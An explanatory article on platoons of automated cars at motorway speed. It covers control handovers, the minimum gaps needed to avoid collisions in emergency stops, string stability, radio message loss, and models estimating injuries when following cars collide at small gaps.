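# Self-driving cars travelling close together at high speed: catastrophic failure and sudden handover between automatic and manual control

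## What are platoons of automated cars, and what is a handover of control?

A platoon is a group of vehicles that follow one another closely under automatic control, usually with a radio link between them. The gap between the rear bumper of one vehicle and the front bumper of the one behind may be only a few metres at motorway speed, far less than a human driver could safely keep. Since the 1990s engineers have demonstrated platoons of cars, trucks and both together, mainly hoping to fit more traffic onto existing roads and save fuel. A handover is any transfer of control between the automation and a person, in either direction. For example, a driver may take the wheel back before an exit, or switch the automation on after joining the motorway.

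### A platoon of three cars

A platoon might consist of three cars travelling at 90 km/h (25 metres a second) with 6 m gaps between them. Either a person or the automation may drive the first car, while the second and third run automatically. The cars could have the same equipment as the eight Buick LeSabres that California PATH ran as a platoon in San Diego in 1997. PATH, a research partnership of universities, industry and the state transport department, describes its work in *Vehicle Platooning and Automated Highways*.

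Each car has a forward-looking radar that measures the distance to the car ahead. Magnetometers under the bumpers detect magnets buried every four feet (1.2 m) along the lane, and a computer uses the strength of the field to calculate how far the car is from the lane centre. The third car receives the speed and acceleration of the first two cars by radio 50 times a second. Its computer uses all of this information to calculate a desired acceleration, then adjusts the throttle or brake to achieve it. A motor on the steering column keeps the car within about three inches of the lane centre.

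The radio link's value is clearest when the first car brakes. With radar alone, the third car cannot respond until it detects the second car slowing. Shladover, Nowakowski and Lu (2014), in *Using Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control (CACC) to Form High-Performance Vehicle Streams*, put the delay from each car to the next at 1.5 seconds for a high-performance vehicle. On that estimate, the third car begins to respond 3 seconds after the first. At this speed, it covers 75 m in that time, more than twelve times its gap. With the radio link, a follower can receive a braking command within a tenth of a second of the car ahead receiving it, before that car's speed has changed measurably.

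### Cruise control, cooperative cruise control and platoons

Ordinary adaptive cruise control, a common feature of new cars, uses only the car's own sensors. It holds a set time headway, which is the number of seconds the car needs to cover the distance to the vehicle in front. At 25 metres a second, a spacing of 50 m is a headway of 2 seconds. (Shladover and colleagues point out that this is strictly a "time gap", because headway is measured from front bumper to front bumper. Many writers ignore the difference, which is the length of one car.) Cooperative adaptive cruise control also uses data radioed from vehicles ahead, so it can hold a shorter headway, but the driver still steers.

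A tightly coupled platoon instead keeps the same gap in metres at any speed, so that the people inside feel as if the vehicles were mechanically linked. A constant gap is harder to control than a constant headway, and it is stable only if the first vehicle broadcasts its motion to all the others.

| System | Data used for speed control | Spacing | Gap at 90 km/h | Who steers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
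| Adaptive cruise control | Own sensors | 1.1 to 2.2 s | 28 to 55 m | Driver |
| Cooperative adaptive cruise control | Own sensors, plus radio from at least the car ahead | 0.6 to 1.1 s | 15 to 28 m | Driver |
| Tightly coupled platoon, San Diego 1997 | Own sensors, plus radio from the car ahead and the leader | Fixed distance | 6.5 m | Automation |

Human drivers keep an average headway of about 1.4 seconds, or 35 m at 90 km/h. In a California PATH road test, members of the public spent 35% of their following time at headways between 0.6 and 1.1 seconds, so cooperative cruise control automates a spacing that many drivers already choose. A 6 m gap at 90 km/h is a headway of 0.24 seconds, well below that range.

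Researchers use the word "platoon" in different ways. Shladover and colleagues reserve it for vehicles that keep a constant distance apart, and call a line of cars under cooperative adaptive cruise control a "string". The *Final evaluation report on vehicle data* (2023) from the Dutch research organisation TNO uses the word more broadly, applying "platooning systems" to trucks with cooperative adaptive cruise control. A result from "a platoon" may therefore come from vehicles a few metres apart or from something close to ordinary traffic, and that difference matters a great deal for safety.

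### Levels of automation

The engineering society SAE grades automation by how the car and the person divide the work. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, but a person must supervise it throughout. For example, the car may hold its lane on a motorway while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, the driver may stop watching but must respond to a takeover request, the signal to resume control. An example is a system that drives in traffic jams and requests a takeover when the jam clears. At Level 4, the system doesn't need a person to take over within its permitted conditions. An example is a robotaxi that serves one district of a city and pulls over by itself if something goes wrong.

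Cooperative cruise control, which leaves the steering to the driver, is only Level 1. The following cars in SARTRE, a European platoon project, were probably closest to Level 3, because they were meant to drive themselves but required their drivers to stay available in case the platoon had to dissolve.

These levels set out what the driver is supposed to do, but what the driver actually does can differ. For that reason, Lu, Happee and colleagues (2016), in *Human factors of transitions in automated driving*, based their classification on actual behaviour. If two people use the same system in the same car, and one watches the road constantly while the other glances up now and then, Lu and colleagues place them in separate driving states, although the car's level is the same.

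### Why anyone wants small gaps

The older motive for platooning is to increase road capacity. At 65 mph (105 km/h), a platoon of eight cars with 6.5 m gaps, plus 60 m of clear road before the next platoon, takes up roughly 146 m of lane, so about 5,700 cars an hour could pass a given point. California PATH reduces this by a quarter to allow for cars entering and leaving, which gives about 4,300, compared with about 2,000 under manual driving.

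That calculation is for a lane full of automated cars, and the gain shrinks quickly as ordinary cars mix in. In the simulations that Shladover and colleagues review, cooperative cruise control raised capacity to almost 4,000 cars an hour when every car had it, but the gain was negligible when few did, because equipped cars seldom followed one another. Ordinary adaptive cruise control did little for capacity however many cars had it.

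The other motive is to reduce air resistance. Wind-tunnel tests at the University of Southern California found that drag could fall by half when cars travel about half a car length apart, and analysts at UC Riverside estimated that such reductions would improve fuel economy by 20 to 25%. Savings are smaller at gaps that people have driven. Toyota researchers ran three cars at fixed gaps and measured savings for the followers of 6% at 30 m, rising to 10% at 10 m. Designers who want to save fuel therefore have reason to choose the very smallest gaps, which leave the least room for error.

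### From automated highways to road trains

Early researchers imagined an automated highway system, a road or lane reserved for vehicles under automatic control. A team under Robert Fenton built its first automated vehicle in 1962, according to Ohio State University's *Robert Fenton* (2021), and General Motors sponsored early work on automated highways with the Radio Corporation of America. *Automated highway studies at the Ohio State University* (Fenton and Mayhan, 1991) describes a programme that ran from 1964 to 1980 and covered safe headways, speed control, steering and the operation of the highway as a whole. A federal transport law revived the idea in 1991, and Government Technology reported that the goal was to have automated highways in public use by 2020. The consortium in charge demonstrated its work in August 1997 on the car-pool lanes of Interstate 15 in San Diego. A platoon of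 eight Buicks held 6.5 m gaps to within 10 cm at steady speed and 20 cm while accelerating or slowing, and one car left the platoon, cruised for a mile in the next lane and rejoined at the tail. *Automated Highways and the Free Agent Demonstration* also lists lane-departure warning, obstacle avoidance and mixed automated and manual driving as part of the programme. Investment afterwards moved towards cars that need no special road, and the 2020 target lapsed.

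SARTRE, short for Safe Road Trains for the Environment, ran from 2009 to 2012 and aimed to use motorways without modifying them. *Periodic Report Summary 2*, on CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, describes a lead truck driven by a trained professional, followed by a second truck and three cars under automatic control. eeNews Europe's *Automatic road train tested on public roads* reported that the project first drove a road train among other road users on a motorway outside Barcelona, covering 200 km in a day. The road trains ran at up to 90 km/h with gaps of at most 6 m, and Volvo Cars' *Volvo Car Corporation concludes following the SARTRE project* gives 4 m for some runs. Later work focused mostly on trucks, which European and Japanese projects had also studied before SARTRE ended. One reason may be the larger cut in emissions, as SARTRE estimated that platooning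 could save up to 2.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year for a truck and 0.1 tonnes for a car. Six manufacturers drove truck platoons to the Netherlands in 2016, and in 2022 TNO tested two trucks with a later version of such systems on the public road between Venlo and the port of Rotterdam.

### Kinds of handover

In *When terminology hinders research*, Maggi, Romano and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 300 papers and found that some authors treat "handover" and "takeover" as synonyms, while others call every change of control a "takeover". They propose that every transition involves both a handover by one party and a takeover by the other.

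Inconsistent definitions also make figures hard to interpret. An influential 2013 study by Gold and colleagues defined "takeover time" as the warning a driver receives before the automation reaches its limit. A later international standard defines it as the time the driver needs to respond. A takeover time of seven seconds could therefore mean a generous warning or an alarmingly slow response. For a question about safety, the more useful meaning is the time from the takeover request to the driver's first deliberate steering or pedal input.

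Lu and colleagues sort changes of control into six types, according to who starts the change, who is in control afterwards and whether the change is mandatory. Other schemes are based more on urgency. *A taxonomy of autonomous vehicle handover situations*, for example, separates scheduled, emergency and non-emergency handovers. For a vehicle a few metres behind another, the amount of notice probably matters most, and on that basis handovers are planned, requested or unannounced.

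In a planned handover, the driver and the system are both prepared for the change. A driver approaching an exit would first let the system open up the gap. The San Diego car did much the same when it signalled the lead car and then dropped back, and the car behind it dropped back too. A planned handover to the automation can happen in stages. In one version of the SARTRE concept, the system took over speed control to bring a joining car alongside its place in the platoon, the driver changed lanes, and automatic steering began only after that.

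A requested handover starts with a signal from either the automated system or the driver. The San Diego cars were designed to signal the driver to intervene if a brake or throttle actuator failed. A driver could also switch the automation on by pressing a button on the steering wheel.

In an unannounced handover, control changes without usable notice. The automation may cut out, or the driver may cancel it by accidentally touching the brake pedal. Control passes the other way when automatic emergency braking overrides the driver.

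Lu and colleagues note that there may also be a control task that neither the driver nor the automation is performing, as would happen if the automatic steering switched off while the driver believed it was still working. Even a driver who has responded may not yet have full control. *Am I Driving or Are You or Are We Both?* distinguishes control sufficient to steer and manage speed from full control, in which the driver is completely aware of the situation.

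### The two concerns

A catastrophic failure leads to a collision severe enough to kill or seriously injure people, possibly in several vehicles. The concern is whether platoons at motorway speed would have some rate of such failures that no design could eliminate, and how high that rate would be per kilometre or hour of driving. Many faults are less serious. For example, when a radio link failed in the San Diego design, the system widened some gaps to as much as 15 m and the platoon kept going.

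Two measures describe how severe a collision is. Impact speed is the difference in speed between the vehicles at the moment they touch. If the second car is travelling at 90 km/h when it hits a first car that has slowed to 70 km/h, the impact speed is 20 km/h. Delta-V is the change in one vehicle's speed caused by the collision, and it is a main predictor of injury. If two cars of equal mass move on together after the collision, the delta-V of each is about half the impact speed, here 10 km/h.

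Sudden handover is a separate concern, in which a vehicle switches between automatic and manual control, in either direction, with no warning or too little to act on. It can happen in any partly automated car, but it is worse in a platoon because the driver takes over at a gap chosen for a system that responds in about a tenth of a second. A person would normally keep several times that distance.

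Most self-driving cars today do not form platoons. Robotaxis drive singly, and recent platoon trials on public roads have mostly involved trucks. Concern about catastrophic failure in platoons of cars therefore partly relates to a proposed use, whereas drivers of cars already on sale can face a sudden handover.

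## How close can automated cars follow without colliding in an emergency stop?

At 30 metres a second (108 km/h), an automated car could in principle follow 4.5 m behind another and stop safely in an emergency, if their brakes are equally good. If the follower's brakes are a quarter weaker, it needs about 23 m. Both figures come from a calculation comparing the two cars' stopping distances.

### The minimum gap

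Suppose that two cars are travelling at the same speed, v, when the leader brakes with a constant deceleration a_L. The leader stops after covering v²/(2a_L). The follower carries on at speed v for a delay t, which includes the time for the warning to arrive, for the computer to respond and for the brakes to take hold. It covers v × t in that time, then brakes with deceleration a_F and covers another v²/(2a_F). To avoid a collision, the follower's total distance must be no more than the leader's distance plus the gap, so the smallest safe gap is:

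gap = v × t + v²/(2a_F) − v²/(2a_L)

At 30 m/s, a lead car braking at 8 m/s² stops in 56 m. If the following car also brakes at 8 m/s², the gap only has to cover the distance the follower travels before its brakes come on, which is 4.5 m for a delay of 0.15 seconds. If the follower manages only 7 m/s², it takes 64 m to stop once its brakes are on, and the gap must be about 12.5 m. The table repeats the calculation for a human driver who takes 1.5 seconds to brake. Its last column gives the gap needed if the lead car stops instantly.

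| Follower's braking | Computer, 0.15 s delay | Human, 1.5 s delay | Computer, leader halts instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 4.5 m | 45 m | 61 m |
| 7 m/s² | 12.5 m | 53 m | 69 m |
| 6 m/s² | 23 m | 64 m | 80 m |

Human drivers' average headway of 1.4 seconds is 42 m at this speed. Even with equal brakes, they would need slightly more than that to avoid a collision in an emergency stop, so ordinary traffic fails this test too. Drivers mostly avoid collisions because the car ahead seldom brakes at full force without warning.

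The formula compares where the two cars come to rest, so it is right only if they are closest at the end of the stop. This is always true when the follower brakes no harder than the leader, because the follower is then faster from the moment the leader brakes, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped.

A follower with better brakes may come closest to the leader partway through the stop, and the formula then understates the gap needed. If the leader brakes at 7 m/s² and the follower at 8 m/s², the formula gives a gap of minus 3.5 m. But the leader has already lost about 1 m/s by the time the follower's brakes act, and the follower doesn't match its speed until 1.2 seconds into the stop. By then the gap has shrunk by 0.6 m, so the cars must start at least that far apart. The general expression for this minimum gap is a_L × a_F × t²/(2(a_F − a_L)), which applies only if the follower matches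 the leader's speed before the leader stops. With a human delay of 1.5 seconds, the leader would stop first, and the original formula gives the correct gap of 37 m.

### Why brakes matter more than computer delay

Even a computer that responded instantly would shorten the gap needed by only 4.5 m in this example. The gap must be 8 m longer if the follower's brakes are weaker by 1 m/s², and 19 m longer if they are weaker by 2 m/s². That 19 m is equivalent to an extra delay of more than 0.6 seconds, four times the automatic system's total delay.

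With a human driver, weaker brakes add the same 19 m to the gap needed, but the driver's delay adds 45 m. Automation removes most of that delay but doesn't improve the brakes, so the difference in braking becomes the main limit on how close cars can follow. The distance this difference adds rises with the square of speed, while the distance covered during the delay rises only in proportion to speed. At 15 m/s, the braking difference of 2 m/s² adds less than 5 m.

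With a 6 m gap at 30 m/s, the follower travels 4.5 m during the delay, which leaves 1.5 m for any difference in braking. If the leader brakes at 8 m/s², the follower must brake at 7.8 m/s² or more to avoid a collision, so its brakes can be at most 3% weaker.

### Allowing for the brakes of real cars

Real cars differ by much more than 3%. *Safety and Throughput Analysis of Automated Highway Systems* (Godbole and Lygeros, 2000) calculates the gaps that such differences require. It treats an emergency as a game in which the car ahead does whatever is worst for the follower, and the follower makes the best possible response. In the worst case, both cars brake as hard as they can. A program then finds the smallest starting gap that avoids contact by checking the gap at the end of the stop and at any moment when the two speeds are equal.

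In the calculations, the follower responds after 0.1 seconds. Its deceleration then builds up at 75 m/s³, taking about another 0.1 seconds to reach 8 m/s². This gradual build-up adds about as much distance as an extra 0.05 seconds of delay, so the total effective delay is close to the 0.15 seconds in the worked example. The method also assumes that every car is automated and that steering works perfectly.

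Godbole and Lygeros used optimistic and pessimistic braking figures for passenger cars. The optimistic figures came from consumer tests of new cars on dry roads, and the pessimistic ones from manufacturers' specifications, weighted by sales and reduced by 30% to allow for worn tyres, worn brakes and changing road conditions. If only the follower in the worked example lost 30% of its braking, the minimum gap would rise from 4.5 m to about 29 m.

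The gap also depends on how much information the follower's computer has. If it has data on the braking ability of both cars, it can keep the minimum gap for that pair. If it has data on neither, it must allow for its own car having the weakest brakes in the range and the car ahead having the strongest. With the pessimistic figures, Godbole and Lygeros found that this could require up to 150 m between platoons.

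Cars that can estimate their own braking ability do much better. Godbole and Lygeros calculated that a lane of such cars, driving singly, could carry about 5,000 an hour with no collisions in an emergency stop. California PATH's unadjusted figure for platoons of eight is only slightly higher, at 5,700. Most of the extra road capacity may therefore be achievable without cars driving a few metres apart, as long as they can reliably measure their braking ability on the move.

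Godbole and Lygeros found that the usual gaps of 1 to 5 m within a platoon cannot guarantee a stop without collisions if brakes or delays differ. They simulated platoons of five cars at 25 m/s. The leader braked fully, and each follower did the same once a warning reached it, with a delay of 0.05 seconds from each car to the next. The share of stops without a collision was 48% with 5 m gaps, 19% at 3 m, 3% at 2 m and 0.1% at 1 m. However, cars that start closer together may hit each other more gently. Widening the range of braking ability had a large effect on the pattern of collisions, while changing the radio delay had little effect. This supports the simpler calculation, in which brakes matter more than computer delay.

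### Braking at the pace of the weakest car

A platoon can avoid many of these collisions if the leader brakes less hard than it can. In one rule that Godbole and Lygeros used, the leader's deceleration must not exceed the first follower's maximum deceleration divided by 1.15. The divisor rises to 1.2 for the second follower, 1.25 for the third and 1.3 for any car further back. If the leader can brake at 8 m/s² but the first follower can brake at only 7 m/s², the leader brakes at no more than about 6.1 m/s². Stopping from 30 m/s then takes it 74 m instead of 56 m.

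This works only when the leader has 74 m in which to stop. If an obstacle is 60 m ahead, the leader must either hit it or brake harder than the cars behind can. If a fault jams its brakes on, the leader cannot limit its braking to what the cars behind can match.

Operators could also group cars with similar brakes into platoons, as Godbole and Lygeros recommend. They calculate that turning away cars with weak brakes would reduce the number and severity of collisions. Another option is to order the cars in a platoon by braking ability, with the weakest at the front and the strongest at the back. Each follower would then need a gap of less than a metre in the example above, but the whole platoon would take as long to stop as the car with the weakest brakes. Cars would also have to change places whenever one joined or left.

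Designers must also choose the distance between platoons. A collision can stop the last car in a platoon faster than its brakes could, which leaves less room for the platoon behind. Godbole and Lygeros calculated the spacing needed to keep collisions in one platoon from spreading to the next, and found that it removed most of the gain in capacity from platooning. At that spacing, platoons of up to seven cars carried roughly as many cars an hour as single cars did. They thought this result was probably too pessimistic, because the spacing always allows for a very rare combination of events.

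### If the leader halts instantly

A stricter rule requires a follower to be able to stop in time even if the car ahead stops instantly. The leader's braking distance then drops out of the formula, and the minimum gap in the worked example rises from 4.5 m to 61 m, a headway of about 2 seconds. With cars 5 m long, a lane would carry about 1,640 cars an hour at 30 m/s, fewer than the roughly 2,000 that human drivers manage. Most of the saving in air resistance would also disappear at a gap of 61 m.

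Platoons therefore break this rule. Their gaps are short because designers assume the leader will travel another 56 m before it stops, which is reasonable as long as only the brakes slow it down. If the leader hits a stationary lorry or a bridge support, it may stop within a few metres, and the automation cannot keep the car directly behind from crashing into it. This risk is easier to accept in a reserved lane with few obstacles than on an ordinary motorway.

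Moode, Soriguera and colleagues simulated stops of both kinds in *Exploring Safety in Platoons of Connected Autonomous Vehicles*. Their spacing rule has the same form as the formula above, with an allowance for unequal brakes and an extra half-metre. At 30 m/s the rule gives a gap of about 15.5 m, enough for a follower whose brakes are roughly a fifth weaker than the leader's. No cars collided when the leader slowed at up to 1g (9.8 m/s²), about the limit of its brakes. However, every follower could also brake at 1g, so the simulations didn't test the allowance for weaker brakes.

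Moode and colleagues then had the leader slow at up to 10g, as it might if it hit something solid. At 10g it stops from 30 m/s in less than 5 m. Five followers crashed when each relied on its normal following controls, but only two crashed when all of them braked fully as soon as the system detected the emergency. The car directly behind the leader had about 20 m to stop in and needed at least 46 m, so faster communication could not have prevented its collision. Immediate braking helped the cars further back because they had more room.

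### String stability

Much of the research on platoon control concerns a different property, string stability. A platoon is string stable if a disturbance in speed or spacing does not grow as it passes back along the line. Suppose the leader briefly slows by 2 m/s. If each car slows by 90% as much as the car ahead, the tenth follower slows by 0.7 m/s, but if each slows by 110% as much, the tenth slows by 5.2 m/s. In the second case, small corrections at the front would become hard braking at the back, and a long enough platoon would eventually have collisions in ordinary driving.

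String stability is necessary for long platoons, but it doesn't prevent collisions in an emergency. It keeps a disturbance from growing as it passes from car to car, but the disturbance may be too large to begin with. For example, suppose the cars are 6 m apart and, in a hard stop, the first follower closes in by 7 m, the second by 6.3 m and the third by 5.7 m. The disturbance shrinks, as string stability requires, but the first two followers each hit the car ahead. The usual calculations also assume that each car can brake as hard as its controller commands. A car that can brake at only 6 m/s² can't follow a command for 8 m/s², however well its controller is tuned.

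Lost radio messages are another reason. *A Simulation Framework with Guaranteed Error Bounds for Safety and Fuel-Efficiency Analysis* (Chen and Cetinkaya, 2025) simulated ten vehicles travelling at 30 m/s with gaps of 18.3 m, about three times the gap in a tightly coupled platoon. Every 0.1 seconds, each vehicle sent its intended acceleration to the one behind. When a message was lost, the receiving vehicle kept using the last one it had.

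In one set of tests, seven of every eight messages failed, so an update arrived only every 0.8 seconds. Chen and Cetinkaya varied how strongly the controller responded to an error in spacing and to the error's rate of change. With the spacing-error setting at 0.2, string stability required a rate-of-change setting above 0.3, but the platoon still collided at rate-of-change settings of up to 0.7. For three combinations of settings that led to collisions at a time gap of 0.6 seconds, they also tried different gaps. The vehicles avoided a collision once the gap reached about 0.68 to 0.75 seconds, depending on the settings.

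When 80% of messages failed at random, vehicles using one of the better settings stayed more than 8 m apart in a typical run, but a few of the 10,000 runs ended in a collision. A short series of road tests would probably have missed these rare cases. With a weaker setting, safety fell sharply once more than 70% of messages failed, and when 82% failed, two vehicles reached the point of contact in at least a quarter of the runs.

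The leader in these tests braked at only 1.2 m/s², far more gently than in an emergency. That makes the collisions more worrying, but other parts of the model made collisions more likely. The vehicles took about 1.5 seconds to reach two-thirds of the deceleration that the controller requested. They also had no fallback for a poor radio link, whereas the San Diego cars widened their gaps when the link failed. The thresholds would probably differ for cars with faster brakes. Even so, the tests show that a platoon can satisfy the condition for string stability and still collide when its messages stop arriving.

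### When a slower car merges in front

The calculations so far assume that both cars start at the same speed. This is reasonable for a settled platoon, but a car joining from a slip road may be slower than the traffic. It then needs less distance to stop than the car behind it, even with identical brakes.

Barkai, Kreiss and colleagues (2026), in *Transient-Safe Platooning via Dynamic Headway*, derived the safe gap for this case, assuming equal braking and no delay. This gap is the difference between the squares of the two speeds, divided by twice the deceleration, plus a small safety margin. In their example, a platoon is travelling at 7 m/s when a vehicle merges ahead of it at 3.5 m/s. With braking at 4 m/s² and a margin of 0.5 m, the safe gap is 5.1 m.

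The same calculation gives much larger gaps at motorway speed. If a car merges at 25 m/s in front of one travelling at 30 m/s, and both can brake at 8 m/s², the gap must be at least 17 m. A delay of 0.15 seconds raises this to about 22 m. With the same delay, two cars at equal speed would need 4.5 m, so a speed difference of 5 m/s adds about as much to the required gap as a quarter less braking power in the following car.

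Barkai and colleagues also tested whether a standard controller, which sets its target gap based on the follower's own speed, could stop within this minimum distance. The merging vehicle started exactly at the safe gap and immediately braked to a standstill. The distance between the vehicles fell below the 0.5 m margin because the controller did not brake as hard as possible straight away, which the minimum gap requires.

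Their alternative adds the difference in stopping distances to the target gap. The extra distance disappears once the speeds match, and the platoon returns to its normal spacing. Only the vehicle directly behind the merging one needs the new controller. Barkai and colleagues proved that the vehicles further back would also remain safe if they started at their normal spacing, received perfect information from the vehicle ahead and never rolled backwards. The proof does not cover radio delays, but all the vehicles kept a safe distance in a simulation with delays of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds.

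The work was for small electric pods on rails, and the evidence for the controller comes from proofs and simulations. The pods are identical, respond almost instantly and share a fast central communication network. Cars on a motorway have different brakes and tyres, so they would need both the larger gaps in the earlier table and the allowance for merging.

### What gaps have real cars held?

Engineers have made cars follow much more closely than these emergency calculations allow. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles* (Massow, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) describes new controllers fitted to petrol and hybrid production cars. The cars kept less than 3 m apart while pulling away from traffic lights, with a spacing error below 20 cm. Each car received data only from the one directly ahead, which made the system easier to install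 in existing cars.

Without data from the leader as well, such a line has only limited string stability. Massow and colleagues accepted that disturbances would grow along the line and planned to limit the number of cars in it. Each car would add one to a count passed back from the front. A car whose count exceeded the limit would leave a longer, speed-dependent gap and start a new platoon.

In earlier road tests reviewed by Massow and colleagues, the shortest time gaps were about 0.25 seconds for identical vehicles and 0.3 seconds for a mixed group. At 30 m/s these would be 7.5 m and 9 m. Such tests show how accurately a car can follow in normal driving, but not whether it could stop in an emergency without colliding. With the delay and leader from the worked example, a follower 9 m behind could avoid a collision only if its brakes were at most about 7% weaker than the leader's.

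The 3 m gaps are easier to justify at city speeds. With a braking delay of 0.15 seconds, a leader braking at 8 m/s² and a follower braking at 7 m/s², 3 m is enough to avoid a collision up to about 42 km/h. If the follower manages only 6 m/s², the limit falls to 32 km/h. At 108 km/h, the follower would cover more than 3 m before its brakes began to act.

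## Does a very small gap make a collision less severe?

Yes, as long as the leader only brakes hard and both cars stay in their lane. A car following 1 m behind then hits the leader at about 8 km/h, compared with 30 km/h for a car 17 m behind. Since the late 1970s, engineers have used this result to defend gaps that are too short to prevent a collision. The benefit is much smaller at the gaps of 4 to 6.5 m that real platoons have kept, and it largely disappears if the leader hits something solid.

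### Why a close follower hits gently

The argument began with public transport. In 1978, Shladover pointed out that when a vehicle brakes abruptly, the one behind hits it at a low relative speed if the two are either very close together or far apart. *Vehicle-Follower Control for Dynamic Entrainment of Automated Guideway Transit Vehicles* (Shladover, 1979) described a controller that let driverless vehicles on a guideway join and leave trains at cruising speed, with 30 cm between vehicles. *Intelligent Vehicle/Highway System Safety* (Hitchcock, 1995) recounts how the observation about collisions led Shladover to propose platoons. Keeping every vehicle far from the next would waste road space, so he suggested groups of 3 to 20 vehicles, with tiny gaps inside each group and long ones between groups.

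The reason is that the difference in speed takes time to build up. Suppose again that two cars are travelling at 30 m/s, that the leader brakes at 8 m/s², and that the follower brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.15 seconds. During the delay the leader loses 1.2 m/s. After that both cars are braking, so the difference grows by only 2 m/s every second. A follower 1 m behind hits the leader after 0.7 seconds, at a speed difference of 2.3 m/s, while one 10 m behind hits it after 2.8 seconds, at a difference of 6.4 m/s.

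The collision is most severe at a gap of 17.4 m, because the follower then hits the leader just as the leader stops. With a longer gap, the follower slows further before reaching the stopped car, and from about 23 m it avoids a collision.

| Gap | Time until contact | Leader's speed at contact | Impact speed | Delta-V, equal cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.7 s | 24.6 m/s | 2.3 m/s | 1.1 m/s |
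| 3 m | 1.4 s | 19.1 m/s | 3.6 m/s | 1.8 m/s |
| 6 m | 2.1 s | 13.6 m/s | 5.0 m/s | 2.5 m/s |
| 10 m | 2.8 s | 8.0 m/s | 6.4 m/s | 3.2 m/s |
| 17.4 m | 3.75 s | 0 | 8.4 m/s | 4.2 m/s |
| 20 m | 4.1 s | 0 | 6.2 m/s | 3.1 m/s |
| 23.25 m or more | No contact | | | |

Two formulas produce these figures. If the cars touch while both are braking:

(impact speed)² = (a_L × t)² + 2(a_L − a_F) × (gap − a_L × t²/2)

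If they touch after the leader has stopped:

(impact speed)² = 2a_F × (minimum safe gap − gap)

The first formula does not include the travelling speed, so a follower 1 m or 6 m behind would hit the leader just as hard at 25 m/s as at 30 m/s. Only the peak impact speed changes, falling to 7.2 m/s at a gap of 12.5 m.

A short gap makes contact gentler but also much more likely. In this example, a follower 20 m behind avoids the leader if it can brake at 6.3 m/s² or more. A follower 1 m behind would have to brake at 8.8 m/s², which is harder than the leader brakes. With identical brakes, it would still hit the leader at a relative speed of 1.2 m/s. Shladover's platoon design therefore replaces hard collisions with light but more frequent ones. Both cars are still travelling at around 90 km/h when a light collision happens, so the outcome depends heavily on what they do next.

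### How many people would be hurt?

Anthony Hitchcock, a researcher at California PATH, extended the argument from two cars to a whole line of them. He assumed that one car's brakes lock fully on. He expected designers to build systems that fail this way, because brakes that don't work at all are more dangerous and are likely to cause a serious accident whenever the traffic ahead slows or the car leaves the automated lane.

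Hitchcock's model gave each car a random mass and a random braking ability. In dry weather, 29 cars in 30 could brake at between 0.675g and 0.75g, and the rest ranged down to 0.3g. In wet weather, two-thirds could brake at between 0.405g and 0.45g, and the rest ranged down to 0.25g. Hitchcock could find no data on how much brakes and tyres vary in practice. He based the share of cars with worn tyres on observations in local car parks.

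Each car in a platoon braked fully 0.09 seconds after receiving a warning, which took 0.01 seconds to pass from one car to the next. Cars that collided moved on as a single mass. Hitchcock averaged 25,000 runs for each case and converted the delta-V of each car's first forward collision into a chance of injury. He fitted these formulas to American crash records from 1990 and 1991, with V as the delta-V in metres a second:

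- any injury: 1 − exp(−(0.143V + 0.000806V³))
- moderate injury or worse: 0.0061 × V^1.7
- serious injury or worse: 0.0062 × (V − 3.3)^1.5
- death: 0.000032 × (V − 3.3)^3.2

A moderate injury on this scale, such as a compound fracture, usually means several days in hospital. The last two formulas apply only above 3.3 m/s, which Hitchcock treated as a threshold because the records contained no serious injuries or deaths below that speed.

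In the worked example of two equal cars, a collision has a 0.8% chance of causing a moderate injury or worse if the gap is 1 m, and a 7% chance if it is 17.4 m. The delta-V exceeds the threshold for death only at gaps between about 10.6 m and 19.6 m. A collision at a 1 m gap is unlikely to put anyone in hospital, but it still has a 15% chance of causing some minor injury.

Hitchcock compared platoons with two other arrangements. In one, every car used adaptive cruise control and braked as soon as it detected the car ahead braking. In the other, the road's control system assigned each car to a moving slot and set how hard it braked. The table gives his results at 25 m/s, where a casualty is a moderate injury or worse.

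| Arrangement | Cars an hour | Casualties per 100 failures, dry | Casualties per 100 failures, wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platoons, 1 m gaps | 8,330 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Platoons, 4 m gaps | 7,780 | 0.90 | 3.51 |
| Platoons, 10 m gaps | 5,330 | 1.42 | 6.44 |
| Adaptive cruise control, 5 m gaps, line of 10 | 7,200 | 1.30 | 4.21 |
| Adaptive cruise control, 5 m gaps, line of 20 | 7,200 | 2.77 | 9.30 |
| Moving slots, 10 m long | 7,200 | 0.28 | 1.27 |

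Platoons with 1 m gaps were also the only arrangement he marked as free of serious injuries and deaths. (He ran the model at 30 m/s too, but his figures for 1 m platoons at that speed are identical to those for one of the slot systems, possibly through a misprint.)

Hitchcock concluded that close platoons were more than ten times better than adaptive cruise control at high flows. That ratio depends heavily on how many cars join the pile-up. If every car brakes fully when the one ahead does, the collisions continue down the line without end, and the model gives an infinite number of casualties. He therefore assumed that drivers further back would notice the trouble and steer or brake to avoid it. If the first ten cars are caught, platoons are about twice as good in the dry and five times as good in the wet, according to the figures in the table. They are more than ten times as good only on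 a wet road with twenty cars caught.

The slot system did better than platoons on dry roads, but only while it had accurate information about how well the cars could brake. When it treated a dry road as wet, casualties rose more than 250-fold. Hitchcock doubted that a central system could have accurate information about the road surface everywhere.

He also tried having cars with cruise control brake only as hard as necessary, to protect the cars behind. With adaptive cruise control, this helped at wide gaps but not at the short ones that raise capacity. Where it reduced the total, it raised the risk for the cars just behind the failure. Each driver is safest braking as hard as possible, so he doubted people would accept such a rule in a system that left the choice to them.

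A mixture of automated and ordinary cars was safer by this measure, because one automated car seldom followed another. At 30 m/s on wet roads with 10 m gaps, casualties in automated cars rose from 0.09 to 1.17 per 100 failures as the automated share of traffic rose from half to five cars in six. The total harm also depends on how often failures occur. For platoons, Hitchcock set a target of about one failure per vehicle in a thousand years.

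### How far to trust the model

The crash records contained few low-speed cases. Hitchcock described the uncertainty below 5 m/s as large, and thought the data on more serious injuries were sparse up to 8 m/s. He believed this affected all the arrangements equally, but collisions in a close platoon fall almost entirely within that range, while those at wider gaps extend beyond it. If the true threshold for serious injury were 2 m/s instead of 3.3 m/s, platoons would lose some of their apparent advantage.

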